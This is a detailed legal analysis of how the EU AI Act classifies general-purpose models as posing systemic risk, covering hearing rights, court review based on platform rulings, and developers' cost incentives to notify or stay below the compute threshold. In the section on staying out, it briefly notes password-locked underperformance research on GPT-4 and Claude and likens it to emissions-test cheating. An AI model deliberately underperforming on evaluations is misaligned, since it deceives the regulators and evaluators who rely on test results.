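Article 94 of the AI Act borrows a set of rights from EU product-safety law. It applies Article 18 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019) to developers of general-purpose AI models, with the necessary changes. Under Article 18, an authority must:

- state the exact grounds for its decision
- send the decision to the company without delay, and explain how and by when the company can challenge it
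- give the company at least 10 working days to be heard beforehand.

The authority may skip the prior hearing if the matter is too urgent, for instance because of a danger to health or safety. It must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the decision.

The better reading is that Article 94 covers designation, though this isn't certain. Article 88 requires the Commission to take Article 94's guarantees into account when it supervises and enforces Chapter V, the chapter on general-purpose models that includes designation, and Article 18 covers "any measure, decision or order". But Article 94 itself is in the part of the Act on supervision and enforcement, and the Commission could argue that classifying a model isn't enforcement.

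If so, the developer has at least two weeks to answer a case that may involve all seven Annex XIII criteria. Two weeks is little time for a company that has to run new tests, but the period must also be "appropriate", which gives the developer a reason to ask for longer.

### The regulation on evaluations and fines

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) contains the most detailed procedural rules. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Article 1 limits the regulation to evaluations of models and to proceedings that may end in a fine, so it doesn't cover designation or the rejection of a developer's arguments.

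In a fining case, the Commission may investigate before it formally opens proceedings. If it finds a likely breach, it sends the developer its preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to submit written observations. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) reported that the March 2026 draft had allowed 14. The regulation doesn't provide for an oral hearing.

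The observations may run to 50 pages of at most 4,700 characters each, not counting annexes that contain only evidence. The Commission may ignore anything that arrives late. A digital document counts as received on the day the Commission sends its acknowledgement, so observations filed on the last evening may count as late.

The developer can see the file only after it receives the preliminary findings. It then gets every document mentioned in them, with secrets blacked out. A small number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may read the rest of the file without redactions, but they may not show it to the developer's staff. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from these advisers. Neither the developer nor its advisers may see the internal papers of the Commission, the AI Board or the scientific panel.

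| | Rejection of a developer's arguments | Designation | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning before the decision | Draft decision, under the Guidelines | Required by the Charter, in no fixed form | Preliminary findings |
| Minimum time to reply | 10 working days, if Article 94 applies | 10 working days, if Article 94 applies | 21 days |
| Length of the reply | No limit set | No limit set | 50 pages plus evidence |
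| Access to the file | Yes, under the Charter and the Guidelines | Yes, under the Charter | Yes, with detailed rules |

The difference is awkward when the Commission designates a model its developer did not notify and also wants to fine the developer. Both cases may depend on whether training took more than 10^25 FLOP, yet the developer would have at least 21 days to respond on that point in one case and possibly only 10 working days in the other. It would be sensible for the Commission to send both sets of findings together and allow 21 days for each.

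A developer that fails to notify the Commission is unlikely to avoid a fine by waiting. The Commission has five years to impose one, starting when the breach ends if it is a continuing breach, and a failure to notify presumably continues until the developer notifies. Each request for information restarts the period, up to a normal maximum of ten years.

Articles 12 and 13 of the regulation do seem to reach further, because they refer to time limits under the AI Act as a whole. Under Article 13, the Commission must consider the right to be heard whenever it sets a deadline, and it may grant an extension if the developer asks in time and gives good reasons. Under Article 12, periods begin on the next working day, so a developer that approves a training run on a Friday could argue that its two weeks to notify start on Monday. A developer would be unwise to rely on this, because the articles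 of the Act that authorise the regulation concern only evaluations and fines.

The rules on evaluations affect designation indirectly because test results may become evidence. The Commission can demand the same access to a model as the developer's own employees have, and it can order the developer to switch off logging that would record what the testers do. PPC Land reported that the business association AI & Partners objected to the draft because a developer couldn't contest the terms of access before complying. The final text requires access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation" but still doesn't provide a way to contest the terms before complying.

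If logging is off during testing, the developer may not know which questions the testers asked or which tools they connected. If the Commission then relied on the results to designate the model, the developer could check them only through the Commission's file.

### A hypothetical designation

Suppose the scientific panel warns the AI Office that a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP is as good as the best models at helping attackers break into hospital computers. The dates assume that the AI Office works quickly.

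| Date | Event | The developer's rights |
|---|---|---|
| 30 August 2027 | The panel sends its alert | None yet. Article 90 doesn't require anyone to tell the developer |
| 6 September | The Commission requests documents | The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the possible fines. The developer can mark its trade secrets |
| 4 October | The Commission sends a draft designation | Right to be heard and to see the file (Charter) |
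| 18 October | Earliest deadline for the developer's reply | At least 10 working days (Article 94, if it applies) |
| 15 November | The Commission designates the model, and the heavier duties begin | Reasons (Charter), exact grounds and information on how to challenge the decision (Article 94, if it applies) |

The developer could go to court after 15 November, or request a reassessment from 15 May 2028.

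The developer and the Commission could disagree about whether the developer may see the alert. If the Commission followed the practice in its fining regulation, it might treat the alert as the panel's correspondence and refuse to hand it over. But the developer can't respond to an alert it hasn't seen, so if the designation relied on the alert, the Commission would have to disclose at least the substance.

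### Delay against haste

In this example, the developer's reply and the Commission's work on it take six weeks, from 4 October to 15 November. During that time the model stays in use and its developer has only the basic duties to meet, which is a real drawback if the panel is right about the hospitals.

However, skipping the hearing would gain less than it seems to. A designation doesn't take a model off the market, and the safety work it requires also takes time. In an emergency, the Commission can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model under Article 93, which doesn't require the model to be designated first. The fining regulation also allows interim measures, but only if there appears to be a breach. That would be hard to show against a developer that stayed below the compute threshold and met its basic duties.

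Acting too quickly can also cause problems, because the developer holds much of the evidence under Annex XIII and can easily spot some mistakes. For instance, a model's benchmark score may be misleadingly high because the test questions were in its training data, and the developer is the most likely to know this. If the Commission designated the model without asking, the developer would have to build a safety programme at once for a model that may not need one, and the Commission might have to defend a weak decision in court.

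A short hearing is therefore worth the delay in nearly every case. Allowing 21 days for a reply adds little time compared with the eight months that the iPadOS designation took. The Commission could close the gap in the Guidelines by promising developers a draft decision and 21 days to respond before any designation. The urgency exception in Article 18 would still apply in the rare case where the Commission can't wait.

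### Trade secrets and the public list

Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, including source code, and to request only strictly necessary data. The Commission must delete data it no longer needs. It may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU only under an agreement that guarantees adequate protection.

To designate a model, the Commission has to compare it with the most advanced ones, so its file may contain unpublished test results from OpenAI or Google. The developer needs those results to argue that its model is weaker, but its rivals have good reason to keep them from a competitor. Letting only outside lawyers and experts read them, as in fining cases, would be a reasonable compromise.

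Disclosing information that a company calls secret can take a while. In a fining case, if the Commission decides that the information can be disclosed, the company has a week to object. The Commission can overrule the objection, but must then wait at least another week before disclosing the information. In a designation, it could avoid most of this delay by relying on published benchmarks wherever they are good enough.

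The list of systemic-risk models that Article 52(6) requires could also reveal information about training compute. A model on the list has usually crossed 10^25 FLOP, so competitors could infer a likely minimum for its training compute. They would already know this about a famous frontier model, but they might not know it about a smaller company's model near the threshold. If the list also showed which models the Commission had designated under Annex XIII, readers could infer that those models' training compute was probably below the threshold.

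A developer that notifies its model and doesn't contest the classification never receives a draft decision, so it has no obvious opportunity to object to the entry. It would therefore be wise to identify any secrets in the notification itself.

### Other companies and the public

Third parties have few rights in a designation. Rival developers and campaign groups can write to the AI Office, but the Act gives them no formal part in the procedure. If a fining case began with a complaint from a company that builds products on the model, the Commission must hear that company before closing the case without a fine, but nobody has an equivalent right when the Commission decides not to designate a model.

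Companies that have heavily modified the model have the strongest claim to be heard. If their changes used more than a third of the original's training compute, designating the original could subject them to the heavier duties too, although they took no part in the procedure. The Commission would probably answer that its decision concerns only the original developer, and that a modifier can dispute its own model's classification in its notification. That answer is fair if the Commission gives the modifier time to find out about the designation.

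Outsiders may never learn why the Commission designated a model, because Article 52 requires it to publish only a list of models with systemic risk. By contrast, the new Article 75d requires the AI Office to publish its decisions against companies whose AI systems break the rules. A published summary of each designation, without confidential information, would help other developers below the compute threshold judge how the Commission applies Annex XIII.

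## How courts review designation decisions

A developer that disputes its model's designation can ask the EU courts to strike the decision down through an action for annulment. The General Court hears the case first, and the losing side can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law.

As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that a dispute over a model's classification under the AI Act has reached a court. This is stronger evidence than the lack of public information about rebuttals, because the EU publishes a notice of each new court action in its Official Journal. Notices usually appear within a few months, so a case filed in October or November could still be missing. For now, the best guide to how courts would rule is their treatment of the Commission's decisions on platforms, most of which they have upheld.

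### Who can sue, and by when

The company that receives a decision can always challenge it. Other companies and individuals normally have to show that the decision is of "direct and individual concern" to them. Member states and the European Parliament can sue without showing any interest of their own.

A developer has two months to challenge a designation in court, counted from the day the Commission notifies it of the decision, plus ten days that the court's rules add for distance. In the earlier example of a model that could help attackers break into hospital computers, the Commission designates the model on 15 November 2027, so the deadline is 25 January 2028. The developer can't request a reassessment until 15 May. If it waits until then, it loses the chance to contest the original decision. It generally couldn't raise the argument later, for example if the Commission fined it for ignoring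 the heavier duties.

A court can annul a designation on four grounds: the Commission lacked the power to act, broke an essential procedural rule, infringed the Treaties or another rule of EU law, or misused its powers. The Commission would break a procedural rule if it failed to hold a required hearing, and would infringe the AI Act if it misread Annex XIII. The court can't write a new designation. It has more power over fines, which Article 101 of the Act lets it cancel, reduce or increase.

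A developer gains most from a court victory when it challenges an Annex XIII designation. Only the Commission's decision created the heavier duties, so annulling it removes them as if they had never applied. Annulment may achieve much less when the developer should have notified the Commission about the model. If the model has high-impact capabilities, the Act itself imposes the duties, and the developer would still have to meet them even if a court annulled the designation because the Commission had skipped the hearing.

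### Which acts a developer can challenge

An act is open to challenge only if it has binding legal effects. No court has applied this test to the AI Act's procedure yet, but the likely results are:

| Act | Can the developer challenge it? |
|---|---|
| Designation | Yes |
| Rejection of a rebuttal | Almost certainly. The heavier duties already applied, but the rejection settles the model's status |
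| Refusal to reassess a designation | Probably, if the developer gave genuinely new reasons. A refusal that only confirms the old decision doesn't restart the clock |
| No answer to a request for reassessment | The developer can call on the Commission to respond and, after two months of silence, sue for failure to act |
| Qualified alert | Probably not. The Commission remains free to ignore it |
| The Guidelines | Probably not by themselves, because they aren't binding. The developer can argue that a decision based on them misreads the Act |

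If a developer notifies the Commission of its model and doesn't object to the systemic-risk classification, the model is classified without a decision, so the developer has nothing to challenge in court. It could probably still dispute the classification if the Commission later fined it.

A developer whose rebuttal succeeds probably can't sue over unwelcome remarks in the Commission's reasons. Apple brought similar legal actions over iMessage, which the Commission had investigated but decided not to designate. Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026) reports that the General Court found these actions inadmissible.

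### How closely judges check technical assessments

Designations will often depend on complex technical assessments, which EU judges don't redo. In *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice said that judges check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, covers everything relevant, and supports the conclusions.

Judges could therefore check whether a model's score of 79% on a biology test was right, but they wouldn't decide whether that score makes the model dangerous. Suppose the Commission designates a model because it matches a leading model's test score, but the leading model kept running out of tokens during the test, as DeepSeek-R1 did in the trial by Hobbhahn and colleagues. The leading model would look weaker than it is, and the designated model would wrongly look like its equal. A court could annul the designation for that reason without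 forming its own view about AI.

The Court of Justice also expects more careful procedure when the Commission has technical discretion. In *Technische Universität München* (1991), it struck down a decision about an imported electron microscope, partly because the Commission's expert advisers lacked knowledge of the relevant sciences. A designation based on biological risk could be struck down for the same reason if nobody who assessed the model knew much biology.

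The General Court annulled a platform designation on 3 June 2026, in Meta's case T-1078/23. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2026), it struck down the gatekeeper designation for Facebook Marketplace but upheld the one for Messenger. PwC's *Digital Markets Act* summarises two mistakes by the Commission:

- It relied only on data from the three years before the designation and ignored changes Meta had made at the end of July 2023, about five weeks before the decision.
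- Its reasons were too thin for Meta to understand the classification or for judges to review it.

The Commission could easily make both mistakes when designating an AI model. Another company could release a stronger model between the draft designation and the final decision, and the Commission would have to take it into account. Annex XIII also doesn't assign weights to its seven criteria or set a pass mark, so a decision that just listed the evidence under each criterion, without explaining how the Commission got from there to its conclusion, would be vulnerable in court.

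A court can uphold a designation even when the regulator made mistakes. In ByteDance's case, the General Court found that the Commission had wrongly dismissed evidence about TikTok's advertising as irrelevant. The Commission had also infringed ByteDance's right to be heard by never telling the company that it thought ByteDance had an "ecosystem" of connected services. ByteDance still lost, because the Commission had other good reasons for rejecting the same arguments.

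To prove a breach of the right to be heard, a company must show that it could have defended itself better and that a different decision can't be ruled out. A developer that complains about a short deadline should therefore tell the court what it would have said with more time, such as that the test questions were in its training data.

Commentators disagree about how demanding this review is. Wolters Kluwer's *The General Court Rejects Apple’s Appeal on its Designation Decision* describes the court as still deferring to the Commission's reasoning. PPC Land's *Opera loses Edge gatekeeper case* (2026) suggests that designations survive or fail depending on whether the Commission has evidence about the particular service. The second view fits the results better, since the judges treated Marketplace and Messenger differently in a single decision.

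### The main platform rulings

| Case | General Court judgment | What the company argued | Result | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, T-1077/23 | 17 July 2024 | The Commission demanded too much proof from a company disputing the presumption | Dismissed | C-627/24 P, undecided on 19 October 2026 |
| Zalando, T-348/23 | 3 September 2025 | The Commission counted too many users, and the rules are too vague | Dismissed | C-724/25 P, pending in October 2026 |
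| Meta and TikTok, T-55/24 and T-58/24 | 10 September 2025 | The Commission set their supervisory fees unlawfully | Fee decisions annulled | By the Commission, in late 2025 |
| Amazon, T-367/23 | 19 November 2025 | The law shouldn't treat large marketplaces as very large platforms | Dismissed | C-40/26 P, and a cross-appeal by the Commission, C-47/26 P, both pending in October 2026 |

The law professor Steve Peers tracks the Zalando and Amazon appeals. In *Meta, TikTok facing EU Commission appeal against supervisory fee court ruling*, Brandstätter (2025) reported the Commission's appeal over the fees.

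### What a developer has to prove

ByteDance's case matters most to developers that dispute the compute presumption, because the rebuttal rules in the DMA and the AI Act share much of their wording. ByteDance argued that it only had to raise doubts about whether it was a gatekeeper. Based on the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly" in the DMA, the General Court set a higher standard, requiring a company's arguments to show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption is in question.

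The Court of Justice may keep this standard. On 15 October 2026 Advocate General Biondi, who advises the Court, proposed dismissing ByteDance's appeal. According to *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past* (Schrepel, 2026), Biondi would require arguments that are "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses". If a company provides them, the Commission would have to open a market investigation.

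The hypothetical developer with a model at 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP would have trouble meeting this standard. The upper end of its biology forecast is above the best model's score. That weakness is easy to identify, so the developer would need better evidence on biology before the Commission decided.

The same standard may not apply to AI models. "Manifestly" appears in the Commission's Guidelines but not in Article 52, so a developer could argue for a lower standard. But a company that meets the DMA standard may only get a market investigation, which it can still lose. The AI Act has no such intermediate stage, so a court could reasonably require more before a model leaves the class. The Guidelines' wording will probably prevail, because EU courts normally expect the Commission to follow its own published guidelines or justify departing from them.

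In ByteDance's case, the judges accepted that evidence doesn't have to be numerical, as long as it relates directly to the presumption. A developer could therefore rely on a description of its model's architecture. The judges also agreed that the Commission could disregard ByteDance's argument that designation would burden a challenger to the established platforms with compliance costs. A small AI developer is therefore unlikely to get its model removed from the systemic-risk class by arguing that the safety duties would make it harder to compete with OpenAI.

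The judges refused to consider ByteDance's comparison of TikTok with Pinterest, LinkedIn and Reddit because the company first made it in court. A company can bring new rebuttal evidence in court only to answer a point in the decision that it had no earlier chance to comment on. The judges cited the DMA's tight deadlines and its rule that arguments must come "with" the notification as reasons for this limit.

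Article 52(2) of the AI Act also lets a developer present arguments "with" its notification, but it sets no deadline for the decision, and many developers will have no test scores yet when they notify. Excluding later scores would be harsh, but a developer shouldn't count on a court to admit them and should send the Commission each important result as soon as it has one.

An Annex XIII designation is different because the Commission bears the burden of proof and the developer has filed no notification to which it could have attached evidence. A court might instead follow competition law, where companies can give the General Court evidence they did not give the Commission, as Schrepel notes.

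ByteDance complained that the Commission had breached equal treatment by being more generous to Microsoft's Bing and Edge. The judges answered that the Commission must assess each case individually and isn't bound by its earlier decisions. The facts also differed. Microsoft's data showed that Bing was one twenty-fifth the size of Google Search and Edge one-tenth the size of Chrome, while TikTok was about half the size of Facebook.

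An AI developer could compare its model with another more precisely by running the same benchmarks on both. But it would need to know how the Commission had treated the other model, and the Commission doesn't have to publish its reasons.

### Missing records and vague criteria

Zalando wanted the Commission not to count customers who saw only products that Zalando itself sells. According to the Law Society Gazette's *Court dismisses Zalando’s EU challenge*, the judges found that the company couldn't tell those customers apart from people who had seen other sellers' products, so the Commission could count everyone.

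For the same reason, AI developers should record compute that counts toward the threshold separately from compute that doesn't. Suppose a developer used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP while building a model and attributes 3 × 10^24 of that to evaluations that don't count. The remaining 9 × 10^24 would be below the threshold. But if the developer's records don't distinguish evaluations from training, the Commission could cite Zalando's case and count the full 1.2 × 10^25.

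Zalando also challenged the law itself. Courthouse News reports that it argued the definition of an "active recipient", or user, was too vague, and that the judges rejected this argument and those on equal treatment and proportionality. The terms in Annex XIII are vaguer, since the DSA attaches a number to its definition. But a developer designated under Annex XIII has no heavier duties until the Commission informs it, so nobody can punish it for misjudging its status beforehand.

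The argument from legal uncertainty is stronger for a developer whose model is below the compute threshold but has high-impact capabilities, because its duties begin without a Commission decision. If the Commission fined the developer for the period before anyone had told it that its model qualified, the developer would have a good case that the law was too uncertain to justify a penalty.

Amazon challenged the DSA's 45-million-user test for marketplaces. Reuters' *EU court dismisses Amazon's request to scrap EU tech label* (2025) reports that the judges accepted that large marketplaces could be included because these too could pose a risk to society. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *DSA* (2025) confirms that the judges dismissed the whole action.

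A developer could similarly argue that 10^25 FLOP is now too low to identify the most advanced models. It would probably lose, because the AI Act, unlike the DSA, lets a company above the threshold show that it is an exception. The developer's best argument would be that Article 51(3) obliges the Commission to update the threshold when necessary, but judges would probably give the Commission considerable discretion to decide when an update is necessary.

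### Whether guidelines can set the method

Large platforms pay the Commission a yearly supervisory fee based on their number of users. For 2023, the Commission counted users with a common method that relied on data from other companies, and it attached the method to each fee decision. According to SCL's *General Court annuls European Commission's decisions setting supervisory fees*, the judges considered the method an essential element of the fee, so it belonged in a delegated act.

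The ruling limits what the Commission can do with Annex XIII through guidelines alone. If the Commission announced that every model scoring above 0.99 on the formula by Hobbhahn and colleagues would enter the systemic-risk class, the formula would decide the outcome, just as the counting method decided the fee. A developer could argue that such a rule needs a delegated act, which Article 52(4) gives the Commission the power to adopt.

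Guidelines that only describe how the Commission usually weighs the evidence should survive court review, provided that it still considers each model individually. The Commission could also explain its method in each designation, as long as it assesses all seven criteria and doesn't in practice apply a fixed formula.

The existing rules on counting compute may be more open to legal challenge. A developer whose model is over the threshold only because the Guidelines count discarded synthetic data could argue that a rule this important belongs in a delegated act. It could point to Article 53(5), which lets the Commission set methods for measuring and calculating compute by delegated act, although that power concerns technical documentation.

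The Commission would answer that it is only interpreting the word "cumulative" in Article 51. This is a good answer because a court can decide for itself what that word means, whereas the DSA contained no ready-made method for counting users to calculate the fee. The developer might do better to argue that the Commission's interpretation is wrong.

Even a successful challenge might bring little immediate relief. When Meta and TikTok challenged their DSA fees, the judges annulled the fee decisions but kept them in effect for at most 12 months after the judgments become final, so that the Commission could correct its method, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025). They found no error in the obligation to pay. A court could likewise leave a model in the systemic-risk class while the Commission adopted its method in the proper form.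 The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the Commission could add the fee method to an existing delegated regulation. The Commission has no delegated act on Annex XIII to amend.

### Duties continue during the case

Challenging a designation in court doesn't suspend it. The developer has to meet the heavier duties throughout the case unless a judge grants interim relief. To get this relief, the developer must show that its case has some merit and that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment. The judge also weighs the developer's interests against the public's.

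ByteDance asked the General Court for relief, arguing that the DMA's duties would seriously harm its business and hold back innovation. The court refused on 9 February 2024, according to Macfarlanes' *First DMA ruling*, but expedited the case.

Amazon came closer to winning a suspension. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Union*, it asked the General Court to suspend two duties, including one to publish an archive of its advertising. Peers reports that the General Court suspended the archive duty, but that the Court of Justice overturned the order after the Commission appealed. The Court of Justice accepted that publication might cause Amazon lasting harm but gave more weight to the public interest in applying the law.

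AI developers would have difficulty obtaining interim relief from Article 55. Testing and security cost money, and EU judges rarely treat a financial loss as irreparable unless it threatens the company's survival. Developers would also struggle to show irreparable harm from sending information to the AI Office, because that information remains confidential. They would have a stronger case against appearing on the public list of systemic-risk models, because competitors would still know what the list had revealed about a model's training compute even if the developer later won. A developer could ask a judge to keep its model off the list until the judgment while it carries out the safety work.

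Ordinary court cases are so slow that an AI model could easily be obsolete by the time of the ruling. Zalando's judgment came 28 months after its designation, and Amazon's almost 31 months after. ByteDance got its judgment after ten months under the faster procedure, but had to drop some of its arguments to use it.

Stripchat and Meta both received judgments after the Commission had ended the designations in question. Stripchat lost its case, T-134/24, in October 2026. A judgment that late would still matter to an AI developer if the Commission had fined it for breaches while the designation applied.

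### Challenges to a decision not to designate

Rivals can also sue the Commission over a decision not to designate. Opera did this after the Commission accepted Microsoft's argument that Edge wasn't an important gateway. On 2 September 2026, in case T-357/24, the General Court ruled that Opera had the right to sue but dismissed the action, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2026).

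According to PPC Land, the judges let Opera sue for two reasons. First, if the Commission had designated Edge, Microsoft would have had to show Edge users a list of other browsers, probably including Opera. The two browsers had similar levels of use, so the list could have made a real difference to Opera's business. Second, Opera had answered the Commission's questions during the investigation. The Commission called those answers late and incomplete, but the judges considered them sufficient because the DMA gives competitors no right to take part unless the Commission contacts them.

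Opera lost because Edge was small, with 5.8% of web page views in Europe in December 2022, against 59% for Chrome. Microsoft had installed Edge on Windows computers and promoted it heavily, yet it remained far behind. The judges also accepted that Microsoft had limited control over Edge, which depends on Blink, a browser engine that the Chromium project manages.

A rival AI developer would find it harder to get a court to hear its case. If the Commission accepted a rebuttal from Mistral AI, for example, Anthropic could complain that it had to pay for safety testing while a competitor didn't. But imposing the heavier duties on Mistral wouldn't send its customers to Anthropic in the way that a browser list might have sent Edge users to Opera. Anthropic would have to show that the difference in costs substantially affected its own market position.

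If a rival did get that far, it could also cite the part of the judgment that requires the Commission to investigate diligently and consider relevant material that it has or could reasonably obtain, not just what the company seeking an exemption submits. The Commission would probably breach this duty if it accepted a developer's benchmark scores and ignored much higher published ones.

The rival would have less success arguing that the Commission should have applied Annex XIII to the rebuttal. Opera made a comparable argument about the DMA's criteria for services below the thresholds, and the judges treated the two procedures as separate. The Commission could therefore accept a rebuttal without considering the number of users, and then designate the same model under Annex XIII because of its reach.

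Campaign groups have even less chance of bringing a case, because caring about public safety isn't enough to show that a decision concerns them individually. Greenpeace lost on this point in 1998, in its challenge to EU funding for two power stations in the Canary Islands. A government or the European Parliament could bring the case instead, since neither has to show individual concern.

The Commission's inaction is harder to challenge in court than its acceptance of a rebuttal. To win a case for failure to act, the applicant must show that the Commission had a duty to act, but Article 52 provides only that it "may" designate a model. Opera had a published decision to challenge, whereas outsiders may never learn that the Commission has accepted an AI developer's rebuttal. A campaign group that suspects this has happened can request the documents under the EU's transparency rules and, if the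 Commission refuses, challenge that refusal in court.

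## What developers and regulators gain or lose by each route

The systemic-risk class depends mainly on developers reporting their own models, so it matters whether reporting is in their interest. For a company that has crossed the compute threshold and cares only about money, notifying pays when:

C < p × (F + L)

Suppose meeting the heavier duties costs a developer C, and the Commission has a chance p of discovering a failure to notify. If it does, the developer pays a fine F and loses a further amount L. Failing to notify is cheaper than notifying when p is below the break-even chance of detection, C ÷ (F + L).

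### How large the fine can be

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The cap is therefore €15 million for every developer with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

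Small companies get no special cap on fines under this article. The Omnibus set caps for small firms and slightly larger "small mid-caps", but these belong to Article 99, a separate article on penalties, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a legal alert on the final deal. A small mid-cap has fewer than 750 employees and a turnover below €150 million, according to ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026). A company of that size could therefore have a special cap on fines for breaking the rules on high-risk systems but still risk the full €15 million for failing to notify a model.

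The table assumes, purely for illustration, that compliance costs €6 million. The third column also assumes the maximum fine and no other losses.

| Worldwide turnover | Maximum fine | Break-even chance of detection | Same, if the developer must still pay for compliance after detection | Same as the third column, but with a fifth of the maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €50 million | €15 million | 40% | 29% | Notifying never pays |
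| €2 billion | €60 million | 10% | 9% | 50% |
| €20 billion | €600 million | 1% | 1% | 5% |

The fourth column is more realistic than the third, because a developer that is caught must still do the safety work. The last column matters because fines must be proportionate, and a small company is unlikely to receive the maximum for a first offence. If the fine were only €3 million, the company with €50 million in turnover would save money by staying silent, even if it were certain to be caught.

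The model leaves out bankruptcy. A €15 million fine is 30% of that company's yearly turnover, so an owner whose company couldn't survive it would probably notify even if the risk were much lower than 40%.

### What compliance costs

Nobody seems to have published the actual cost of complying with Article 55. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) gives the closest estimate, about €1 million for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP. This includes roughly €480,000 for internal evaluations, €140,000 for outside evaluations, and €360,000 for documentation and quality management. The total was 0.42% of the €234 million that the organisation thought a company had to invest in such a model.

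The estimate is for the European Parliament's 2023 draft, and The Future Society used it to argue for stricter rules. The estimate assumed high San Francisco salaries but left out the cost of protecting a model and its data centre against theft, which could be expensive for a company starting from nothing. If the €1 million figure were right, the break-even chances in the third column would fall to about 7% for the smallest company and 2% for the middle one.

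The code of practice gives little help in estimating the cost of compliance. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, it says only that assessing and reducing systemic risks "merits significant investment of time and resources". But its two-day deadline for reporting a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure implies having staff on call. The article cites a German government estimate of about $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year, but that is for a high-risk AI system.

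Compliance costs matter more to developers with smaller budgets. In late 2024 the European Commission estimated that training a model at the threshold cost tens of millions of euros, while Erben and colleagues estimated about $7 million. Compliance at €6 million would nearly double the lower figure but add only 0.6% to a €1 billion project. The leading laboratories also already do much of the required testing. Companies just above the threshold therefore have the strongest financial reason to avoid systemic-risk classification, and they are also the companies outsiders know least about.

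### Legal ways to stay out

A developer can avoid the heavier duties without breaking the law. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses the word "avoision" for conduct that follows the letter of a law but defeats its purpose, and looks for opportunities for such conduct throughout the AI Act.

The simplest way to stay below the compute threshold is to stop training a little early. A developer planning a run of 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP could cut it by 6%, to 9.9 × 10^24. The model would hardly be worse, and the developer would not have to notify the regulator or pay a fine.

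The rules for counting compute also give developers leeway, because they allow a 30% margin of error and exempt parent models used in distillation. Yew and colleagues add that spreading training across many devices makes compute very hard to measure, which could give a developer a reasonable excuse for not knowing it had crossed the threshold. That excuse would matter under Article 101, which requires the Commission to show at least negligence.

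*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that enlarging an already trained model, instead of starting from scratch, saves 20% to 76% of the compute. A model that would normally take 2 × 10^25 FLOP might then take as little as 4.8 × 10^24. The Commission has since narrowed this loophole by counting the compute used to train any model whose parameters the developer reuses.

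Extra compute used to run a model is harder to regulate. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that performs like one trained with 10^27 because its developer uses 10,000 times as much compute to run it. None of the threshold rules reviewed in *Beyond Training* imposes a duty based on the compute used to run a model. But avoiding compliance this way is expensive, because the developer pays for the extra compute every time someone uses the model. It might suit a company that sells a few very valuable answers, but not one that runs a free chatbot.

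Developers can also make a model look weak by choosing benchmarks it does badly on, or by training it to underperform unless the prompt contains a password, which researchers have done with GPT-4 and Claude. Yew and colleagues compare this to the devices Volkswagen used to cheat in emissions tests. Submitting such results to the Commission would go beyond legal avoidance, though, because Article 101 also penalises misleading answers to its requests.

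### The open-source exemption

According to the European Commission's Guidelines, developers of open models also lose three exemptions once their model poses systemic risk. They must then draw up technical documentation, provide information to companies that build on the model and, if they are based outside the EU, appoint a representative there.

The paperwork is a small burden compared with the duties in Article 55, which include reducing risks and tracking incidents. A developer that has released a model's files can't withdraw the copies or see how people use them, so these duties are harder to meet than for a model offered only through an online service. This gives an open developer a reason to stay below the threshold even if it doesn't mind the paperwork.

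Some models described as "open" do not qualify for the exemption. The Commission denies it to a developer that charges for commercial use, or whose licence requires special permission above a certain number of users. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 has a limit of this kind, so Meta probably did not qualify for the exemption in the first place.

### Why developers below the threshold don't volunteer

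Suppose a developer has trained a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and thinks it equals the best in the world. The developer would not be fined for not telling the Commission, and the heavier duties would start only if the Commission designated the model.

If the developer puts the chance of designation at 20%, waiting has an expected cost of €1.2 million. Volunteering costs the full €6 million if the Commission agrees that the model belongs in the class. Waiting is cheaper unless designation is certain, and even then the developer gains because the duties start later. The only legal risk is that a court might read Article 52(1) literally and require notification.

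The Commission lets companies without a systemic-risk model sign up to the commitments written for those that have one. This is a better option for a developer that wants to be known for its safety work, because it can gain that reputation without taking on the legal duties.

### Reasons to notify

The heavier duties are back-dated for a model above the threshold, so each month its developer delays notification adds another month of missed safety work and can increase the fine.

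Staying silent also becomes riskier for a developer once the AI Office sends it a letter. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing a request for information. The developer would have to choose between admitting that it had not notified the Commission and lying, and a lie would make it very hard to claim that the original failure was an honest mistake.

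The largest potential loss may be access to the EU market. According to KIberblick, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said on 11 September 2026 that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. If the company with €2 billion in turnover earns a fifth of it in the EU, a three-month withdrawal would cost it €100 million in sales, more than the maximum fine. Adding that to L would lower the break-even chance of detection from 10% to about 4%. But the Commission would be unlikely to withdraw a model merely because its developer had not notified the Commission, so this threat matters mostly to developers whose models might do serious harm.

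Developers that come forward can expect some goodwill. In the Guidelines, the Commission promised "particular consideration" to those that had no systemic-risk model on the market before August 2025 and expected trouble complying. It also encourages informal cooperation during training. If developers follow the code of practice, the Commission will focus on checking that they keep to it, and may reduce a fine because of their commitments.

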